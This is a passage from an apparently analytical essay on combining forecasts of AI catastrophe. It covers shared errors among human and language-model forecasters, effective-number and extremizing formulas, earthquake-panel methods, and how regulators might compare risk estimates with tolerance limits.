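If accurate forecasters of AI progress also agreed about catastrophe, their view would deserve extra weight, but so far they do not. In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This does not prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions. The superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, which left little difference in accuracy to compare with their risk estimates. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen, for example, may not carry over to machine intelligence.

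The 2025 survey was entirely about AI, and it also found the two camps about equally accurate. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected it later, but they scored about as well. Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks may not settle the argument. Some people expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, so new records need not change their minds.

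Hartley and French (2021) argue in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* that a shared source of error should show up in experts' answers to test questions, but only if those questions belong to the same field as the real one. In their example, shared knowledge of rare genetic conditions in hamsters has no bearing on whether a bolt in a suspension bridge will break. Questions about benchmark scores belong to the same field as the question of when powerful AI will arrive, but it is much less clear that they belong to the same field as the question of what it would do.

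Correcting an error about how fast AI will advance would also leave most of the disagreement in place. When participants in the tournament's follow-up assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their median estimates of extinction risk rose about three- to fourfold but were still six times apart. The correction would not fix any mistake about how dangerous such AI would be.

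A few resolved questions bear more directly on danger. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Many respondents had doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with basic training make such weapons. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts in another study had also drastically underestimated how much AI would help. Here two groups with different backgrounds seem to have erred in the same direction, by underestimating the danger. Forecasters who expected the public to be more worried than it is may also have expected more pressure for safety than there has been. But an event given a 30 percent chance is only mildly surprising when it happens, and a company's rating of its own product is very different from a catastrophe.

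The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and domain experts a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he does, both groups will again have underestimated the speed of AI progress, but people could still disagree about whether AI will lead to catastrophe.

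## Do estimates from AI models add independent evidence?

Some estimates of AI catastrophe now come from AI models. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Anyone can ask one for a probability, at so little cost that these estimates could soon outnumber human ones. How much independent evidence they add depends on where the models' numbers come from.

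### One question for 241 models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked language models from 33 developers the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, using the survey's exact wording. Kauk found the models on OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, and left out duplicates and specialised systems such as coding assistants. The analysis covers 241 models.

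Each model gave a probability, a 90 percent range around it and a brief explanation, and chose the most likely cause from a list of four. None could search the web. Kauk asked every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The 3,330 requests cost about 35 dollars in total.

At the models' default settings, the median estimate was 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. The models' standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the humans' 23. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because each model's figure is an average of five answers and each human answered once. Judging by how much repeated answers varied in Kauk's data, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, a quarter of the human figure.

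Newer models agreed more closely. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later ones, but the newer models' estimates were not clearly higher or lower. More reasoning also made little difference to the estimates, but it widened the ranges, mostly by raising the upper end. The models gave loss of control over AI as the main cause in 88 percent of answers, and competition between companies or countries in another 10 percent. They hardly ever gave accidents within organisations or deliberate misuse.

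Kauk used a single English prompt, so the study doesn't show whether different wording would change the estimates. Human researchers' median estimate doubled when the question changed slightly. Kauk also cautions that a model's output is not a belief.

### Where does the 10 percent come from?

Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. They plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. About 18 percent of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters", and published polls may have influenced other models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

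For the question the models were asked, the human median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so the models did not simply repeat either figure. They may have reproduced the median for the survey's narrower question about loss of control, which was exactly 10 percent. But 10 percent is also a natural round number for a serious risk that probably won't happen.

Kauk also leaves open the possibility that the models have some information about themselves. Experiments have found that language models can to some degree predict which questions they will answer correctly and describe habits they acquired in training. If this ability improves as models become more capable, advanced models' estimates might be based partly on what such systems can do.

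More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at 3 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words) estimated the risk at 7 percent, and one priced at 16 dollars estimated it at 13.2 percent. This may be because expensive models tend to be more capable and capable models have better information about the danger. But newer models also tend to be more capable, and their estimates were no higher. Expensive models may instead have learned more of what people have written about AI risk, or their developers may have trained them differently.

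Self-knowledge would also answer only part of the question. A model that can predict which sums it will get wrong may not be able to predict whether a future system would seek power, or how governments would respond. Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they stay the same when developers remove published estimates from the training text.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

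Language models are more like climate models than human forecasters are. Their developers use similar methods and much of the same text, and sometimes build one model from another. Kauk's sample is an ensemble of opportunity, with many models from the same developers. The published polls add a dependence that would alarm climate scientists, as if climate models had been tuned to one another's projections for 2100.

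Researchers can also test whether language models make the same mistakes by giving them thousands of questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of tests, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

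Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. As with climate models, considering only the known links between models can understate how dependent they are.

Some of this agreement might arise without shared training. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, so models may choose it independently. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will also be counted as making the same mistake. This could make accurate models look more alike, because questions with wrong official answers would account for a larger share of their errors.

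Fortuna and Bertalanič compared numerical estimates from different models, as well as repeated answers from the same model. They checked for faulty answers and flagged 5.5 percent of the questions, but removing these changed the average error across models by about 5 percent. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. If the same correlation applied to catastrophe estimates, Kauk's 241 models would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

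Other tasks have produced similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applied the eigenvalue formula that Pennell and Reichler used for climate models to 17 models that answer questions about images, and found an effective number of 2.9 independent models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

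These tests concern existing facts, whereas catastrophe estimates are forecasts. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked models from three leading companies 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation comes from luck. Two people who say "50 percent" before every coin toss make identical errors, though neither has reasoned badly. But all three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which looks more like a shared bias.

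### Can models be different enough to help?

Some models differ usefully from the rest. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used 113 questions to search for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Most of the leading models gave very similar forecasts. The best combination used four of the models, and removing Grok 4 reduced its accuracy most, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate on its own. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few questions and no margins of error.

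Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that weighting models' forecasts can make the combined forecast much more accurate. Fifteen models forecast 94 events that happened after their training data ended. A simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better. A weighting formula fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, which was better than any single model. The formula gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others'. Nine models had negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

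However, always answering "50 percent" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the weighted one. Fitting such a formula also requires past questions with known outcomes. There are none for AI catastrophe, so nobody could tell which models deserve extra weight.

### Language models in place of experts

Risk researchers have begun to use language models where human experts would be too slow or expensive. Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each expert can have to make 50 estimates for a single kind of attack, so the nine human experts worked on only one, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. To cover all nine kinds, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. The companion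 paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the same combination of human and simulated panels.

For the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. They also agreed more with one another than the human experts did. When Murray and colleagues combined all the estimates, the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

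In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that existing AI makes attacks less harmful, partly because they expected AI tools to hinder attackers. Their narrow ranges also contributed, because they often left out the small chance of very large losses that the original figures included, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

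Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with two other models. When the same model played different experts, its first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. When different models played the same expert, they differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's views, the difference between experts played by the same model fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Five experts simulated by one model should therefore be counted as much closer to one independent opinion than to five.

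In the same study, language models predicted AI systems' scores on hacking tests well, with typical errors of about 5 points for the two leading models. But the ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the test. They also did worse when extrapolating further. Human experts' median estimate of the sea level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming was 120 millimetres, about twice the models'. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

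Human panels aren't a perfect standard either. Two groups of human experts answering the same questions about AI and malware differed by 16.6 points on average, and one of the models was within 5 points of the first group. But the models matched people best on questions close to known figures, and a catastrophe with no precedent is very far from any known figure.

### What happens when people consult the models?

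Someone who asks a language model about AI risk may treat the answer as a second opinion, even though the model learned from people's opinions. Suppose models put the risk at 10 percent, and everyone moves halfway from their own estimate to that figure, measured in log-odds. A person who started at 1 percent moves to about 3 percent, and one who started at 50 percent moves to 25 percent. The spread halves on that scale, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The next generation of models may then train on these revised estimates, which cluster more closely around 10 percent.

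Consulting a model could still make each person's estimate more accurate, just as following a respected analyst can. But if 100 people with unrelated errors all move halfway towards the estimate of a model whose error is just as large, every estimate will contain half of the model's error. Their average will then be only about as accurate as the average of four people who never consulted the model.

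*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this feedback mathematically. In the model, people repeatedly consult one AI, which also keeps learning from them, and each side mistakes the other's views for independent evidence. A group of 100 people becomes confident of a false answer if they and the AI each give the other's stated views just over a tenth of full weight. The result assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking, or knowledge the AI gains from sources other than people, could counteract the feedback.

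The evidence that this has already happened to forecasters is weak. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Forecasts moved towards the answers language models later gave, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and some of the later forecasts were made only two months after the launch. Spiro also found that forecasters' typical errors on different topics had resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT existed. That comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests that the models inherited some human mistakes. If so, even forecasters who have never used a language model may share its errors.

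In an experiment with 991 people, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) found that consulting a capable language model reduced individual forecasting errors by 24 to 28 percent compared with consulting a weaker one that gave no forecasts. The group's median forecast did not consistently become less accurate. But participants answered only six questions, on topics such as exchange rates and the number of flights a few weeks ahead, and used a model from 2023.

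Showing human forecasts to AI models can also waste information. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reports that two models' forecasts became 17 to 28 percent more accurate after the models saw the median human forecast. But averaging that human forecast with the models' original ones was more accurate still.

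## How can shared assumptions be detected and allowed for?

If ten people consult a language model about the risk of AI catastrophe, their estimates and the model's may amount to eleven separate opinions or to little more than one. Anyone combining such estimates has to find out how they are related, or choose a method that introduces little error when the relationship is unknown.

### Counting families of estimates

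Suppose six people publish estimates. Five rely on the same argument and say 20 percent. The sixth has never read that argument and says 0.1 percent. The plain average is 16.7 percent. Treating the five as one group and weighting the two groups equally gives about 10 percent.

Weighting the families equally is correct only if the five estimates together contain no more information than one of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and all six people are equally accurate, the effective-number formula counts the five as 1.7 independent people, and the weighted average is 12.5 percent. Deciding who belongs in each family also takes judgement. If two of the five turn out to have used their own data, they might belong in a separate family, which gives 13.4 percent. If the sixth person shares a doubtful assumption with the rest, perhaps all six belong together, and the average returns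 to 16.7 percent. Averaging the two original families in log-odds gives 1.6 percent, so the method of averaging can matter far more than how people are grouped.

Tracing an estimate to its source requires information that forecasters rarely publish. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly their process and the evidence they considered, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. It would also help if forecasters recorded whose estimates they had already seen.

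Climate scientists have tried weighting models by how similar their results are, to avoid drawing sharp lines between families. In one method, they convert the distance between two models' results into a similarity between 0 and 1. A model's weight is 1 divided by one plus its total similarity to all the other models, so two identical models that resemble no others each get a weight of 1/2. The sum of the weights is a count of distinct models. For 36 CMIP5 models, the count was 22.5 or 15.5, depending on how close two models had to be to count as similar.

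The same method can also choose a smaller set of models. It keeps models that are both distinct from one another and realistic, judged against observations. Removing near-duplicates without checking realism would discard good models, which modellers tend to copy, and keep isolated bad ones. There are no observations against which to judge the realism of AI catastrophe forecasts. Weighting them by distinctness alone would penalise a forecaster whose argument had convinced many careful readers. Similar estimates are also weak evidence of shared sources, since two people who both answer 5 percent may have reached that number for unrelated reasons.

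Abramowitz and colleagues discourage climate scientists from weighting or selecting models unless they test the method on data they did not use to build it. In one study, selecting models that reproduced past average temperatures well also worked for the future, but selecting models for their past temperature trends improved only the fit to the past.

Nobody has observed the future climate, so the researchers treated one model as the real world. They fitted the scheme to that model's past, checked it against its simulated future, and repeated this with each model in turn. Forecasting researchers could run a similar test by treating one forecaster's estimate of catastrophe as the truth. But an error that every model or forecaster shares would also be in the assumed truth, so Abramowitz and colleagues consider such a test necessary but not sufficient.

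For general use they suggest a simpler rule of one model per institution, with exceptions to drop near-copies from different institutions and keep clearly different models from the same one. The equivalent for AI would be one estimate per argument, so Carlsmith and the ten reviewers who filled in the same chain of premises would together count as one estimate. This is a reasonable check on a plain average, but nobody can show that it is more accurate without outcomes to compare it with. It also may not widen the range. When climate scientists weighted models by realism and distinctness to project Arctic sea ice, the spread narrowed and the projected ice disappeared faster.

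### When should a combined forecast be more extreme?

People who combine forecasts often push the average further towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example of when this makes sense. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it has two heads. Each sees one flip come up heads, which is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each says two in three.

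If both saw the same flip, the combined estimate should also be two in three. If they saw different flips, the odds double twice, from even to 4 to 1, and it should be four in five. The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which answer is right.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains the general rule in log-odds. A forecast is the sum of a starting point, called the prior, and the strength of the forecaster's evidence. Forecasters with the same evidence should have their forecasts averaged. If their evidence is entirely separate, the strengths should be added. Most groups are somewhere between:

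combined log-odds = prior + w × (average log-odds − prior)

Here w is 1 when everyone has the same evidence and equals the number of forecasters when all the evidence is separate. Neyman reports that a w of 2 has worked well on real forecasts.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives a similar multiplier from a model of what experts know. For n interchangeable experts, the multiplier is the sum of their weights, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). This is the effective-number formula again, but r is now the correlation between the experts' information. With 24 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.9. As the correlation approaches 1, the multiplier falls to 1 and the push disappears.

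Shared evidence can even make the plain average too extreme. In another of their examples, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, and each then sees the outcomes of two earlier loans. The first sees two defaults and says 75 percent, while the second sees one default and says 50 percent. The average is 62.5 percent. If the four loans were all different, three defaulted, and the right answer is 67 percent. If both experts saw one of the same loans, it must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. Then two of three loans defaulted, and the right answer is 60 percent. The average is too high in this case because it counts the shared default twice.

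Forecasters of AI catastrophe have read many of the same arguments and use the same METR data, so their average should be pushed only slightly, if at all. Choosing a direction would also be difficult. Lichtendahl and colleagues push an average away from the base rate rather than from 50 percent. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10 percent of days, a 40 percent forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30 percent one. AI catastrophe has no base rate, so the prior has to be chosen some other way. Suppose a group's average, taken in log-odds, is 5 percent and w is 2, which doubles the average's distance from the prior. The combined estimate falls to 0.3 percent with a prior of 50 percent but rises to 73 percent with a prior of 0.1 percent.

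The push also enlarges any error the forecasters share. If everyone's log-odds are 1 too high, a w of 2 makes the combined log-odds 2 too high. The formulas leave this out because they assume that each expert is calibrated, so that events given a 10 percent chance happen 10 percent of the time. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their method to the outcomes of about a million home loans and 73,000 used-car purchases, and it was more accurate than existing rules. There is no such record for AI catastrophe, so an average without a push is the safer choice.

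### What earthquake panels do differently

Grouping and averaging both use whatever estimates already exist. Earthquake specialists instead try to make sure from the start that a panel covers the defensible views.

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how strongly the ground might shake. Experts can interpret the data in several ways, and their differences used to lead to disputes over how much shaking a plant at a given site should withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore co-sponsored a committee to set out a standard procedure, which appeared in 1997.

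The NRC's 2018 guidelines require a study to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The team reviews all the data, models and methods that could matter, and often collects new data. It then builds a logic tree, in which each branch stands for a different model or assumption, and calculates how much each branch adds to the total uncertainty. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout and must confirm in writing that the team was objective and covered the full range. The team must also document enough for someone else to reproduce the result.

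Unlike a survey, an earthquake study has to include a defensible model even if no team member favours it. For AI, such a team would need branches in which AI systems never develop goals of their own, in which progress levels off, and in which people lose control gradually without any AI seeking power. It would also need to revise the tree often, since a single METR report overturned AI forecasts that were three months old. The earthquake guidelines treat every study as a snapshot and explain when new evidence should lead to a revision or a new study.

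The procedure has been widely used. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, operators of US nuclear plants used it to reassess the earthquake hazard at their sites. But the case for it is based on more than 20 years of experience in running such studies, not on comparing their results with later earthquakes. No plant's own record could quickly test the results, because the studies cover shaking so strong that a site might experience it once in 10,000 years.

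Earthquake specialists can use catalogues of past earthquakes to help decide which interpretations are defensible, whereas AI forecasters disagree even about what counts as defensible. If a panel's members and reviewers all came from one community, they might reject the same possibility as indefensible, and the careful procedure would make their shared error look more trustworthy. Recruiting people who already disagree, as the 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants did, lowers this risk.

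Asking for estimates under stated conditions can reveal shared assumptions even on an ordinary panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about slow and rapid AI progress and collected their reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The evidence doesn't settle whether this shared premise is true. The institute could test how much the estimates depend on it by asking everyone to suppose that governments adapt quickly even if progress is rapid. If the estimates hardly changed, a mistake about the premise would have little effect on them.

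Such questions can test only assumptions that someone has noticed. The answers can also share an error that changing the scenario would not reveal, and this could be true of the median expert's estimate of a 10 percent chance of mass death by 2100 under rapid progress.

### How much wider should the range be?

A forecaster can leave room for causes of catastrophe that nobody has listed. Someone who gives 4 percent to an AI takeover and 2 percent to deliberate misuse might add 2 percent for everything else. Ord and colleagues' formula shows that when an estimated risk is very small, the chance that the argument behind it is flawed can matter more than the estimate itself. That is a good reason to add something for unlisted causes, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between 0.2, 2 and 20 percent.

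Another option is to widen the range by a fixed factor. The formulas for shared error give the right factor if r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, is known. For the 24 forecasters whose estimates centre on 10 percent with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the uncertainty of the average is the visible spread multiplied by:

√(1/24 + r/(1 − r))

Without outcomes, r has to be estimated from another subject. Cooke found a correlation of 0.39 on expert panels, which gives a factor of 0.8. The range for the average would then be about 2 to 37 percent, slightly narrower than the forecasters' own spread of 1.5 to 45 percent. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 among three language models, which gives a factor of 1.8 and a range of 0.3 to 82 percent. Neither correlation comes from forecasts of catastrophe, and the 24 answers give no reason to prefer one over the other.

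A widening factor that was once right can become wrong. One chosen in 2007, when the climate models' range looked too narrow, would have made the CMIP6 range even wider when it was already too wide.

Showing the results for several values of r is more honest than choosing one factor and presenting the result as a measurement. Readers can then see whether the choice affects the decision at hand.

### Should governments ignore the numbers?

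Narayanan and Kapoor would go further and keep these probabilities out of public policy altogether. They don't object to forecasting catastrophe for research or private decisions. But they think a government that limits what people may do, such as by restricting the open release of AI models, must justify this to the public. If somebody announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence rather than accept the number. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI catastrophe should be treated the same way, because no past cases or tested theory support them.

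They also doubt that averaging helps, since most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect these biases push estimates up. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. If a future tournament again rewards people for predicting one another's answers, participants may start from the medians already published and adjust them slightly, which would narrow the range without any new evidence.

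These are plausible reasons why forecasters may overestimate the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure by how much. They acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. Their judgement about who bears the burden of proof doesn't make an overestimate more likely than an underestimate.

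The usual reply is that a government acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. If a government cares about expected cost and rejects a $5 billion precaution against a $100 billion disaster, it is acting as if the risk were below 5 percent. An unstated probability is harder to criticise than a published one, and it can rest on the same shared assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay contains an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept for that label, which implies a threshold of about 0.015 percent. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader objects in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that a restriction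 would raise it.

Part of their argument still holds despite this reply. A government can reject a precaution because it costs too much, and say so publicly, without claiming to know the risk. They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader suggests checking that policies also do more good than harm if the risk is high. A government can make both checks without trusting any single estimate, but it still needs some idea of the lowest and highest risks to consider.

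### Setting a limit when the range may be too narrow

A regulator who sets a maximum tolerable risk needs a numerical estimate to compare with it. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, and 24 forecasters give estimates that centre on 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median in the tournament, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. The regulator could compare the limit with the probability averaged over all the errors the group might have made. A more cautious regulator could use an upper estimate, one with only a one-in-ten chance of being too low. The table's figures are all based on a centre of 0.38 percent and the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve in log-odds.

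| r | Average probability | Upper estimate | Under the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.6% | both |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 1.5% | average only |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 5% | neither |
| 0.8 | 10% | 40% | neither |

The forecasters gave the same answers in every row. A regulator who assumed their errors were independent would conclude that the risk was well below the limit, but a moderate shared error would put even the average at twice the limit. The average rises with r because a risk this small can rise much further than it can fall.

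Which figure to use depends on how the regulator set the limit. Suppose a restriction costs 1 billion dollars and would certainly prevent a 100-billion-dollar disaster. It breaks even at a risk of 1 percent. A limit set there already accounts for how much worse the disaster is than the restriction, so the average is the right figure to compare with it. At an r of 0.2, a regulator who used the upper estimate would spend 1 billion dollars to avoid an expected loss of 0.7 billion, wasting 0.3 billion. At an r of 0.5, a regulator who ignored shared error and allowed the activity would save 1 billion but accept an expected loss of 2.1 billion, for a net expected loss of 1.1 billion.

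The case for an upper estimate is stronger when the limit doesn't come from such a calculation, or when the damage is permanent and nobody can agree on its price. Extinction can't be reversed, whereas a government can lift an unnecessary restriction later, although it can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime. But the upper estimate is more sensitive to guesses about r, so a regulator who guessed high enough could ban almost anything. The upper estimate rises more than 60-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the average rises about 25-fold.

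A sensible compromise is to apply the limit to the average, with an explicit allowance for shared error, and to use the upper estimate as a warning. If both are below the limit for every plausible r, the regulator can allow the activity. If only the average is below it, temporary restrictions and more research make sense, because new evidence could change the decision. If the average is above the limit for every plausible r, the regulator has no reason to wait for a better estimate of r.

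The regulator also has to know what the forecasters assumed about regulation. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares the problem to an asteroid on course for Earth. People confident of diverting it might put the risk near zero, but someone would still have to divert it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If a regulator took their low estimates as a reason not to make such rules, the estimates would no longer apply.
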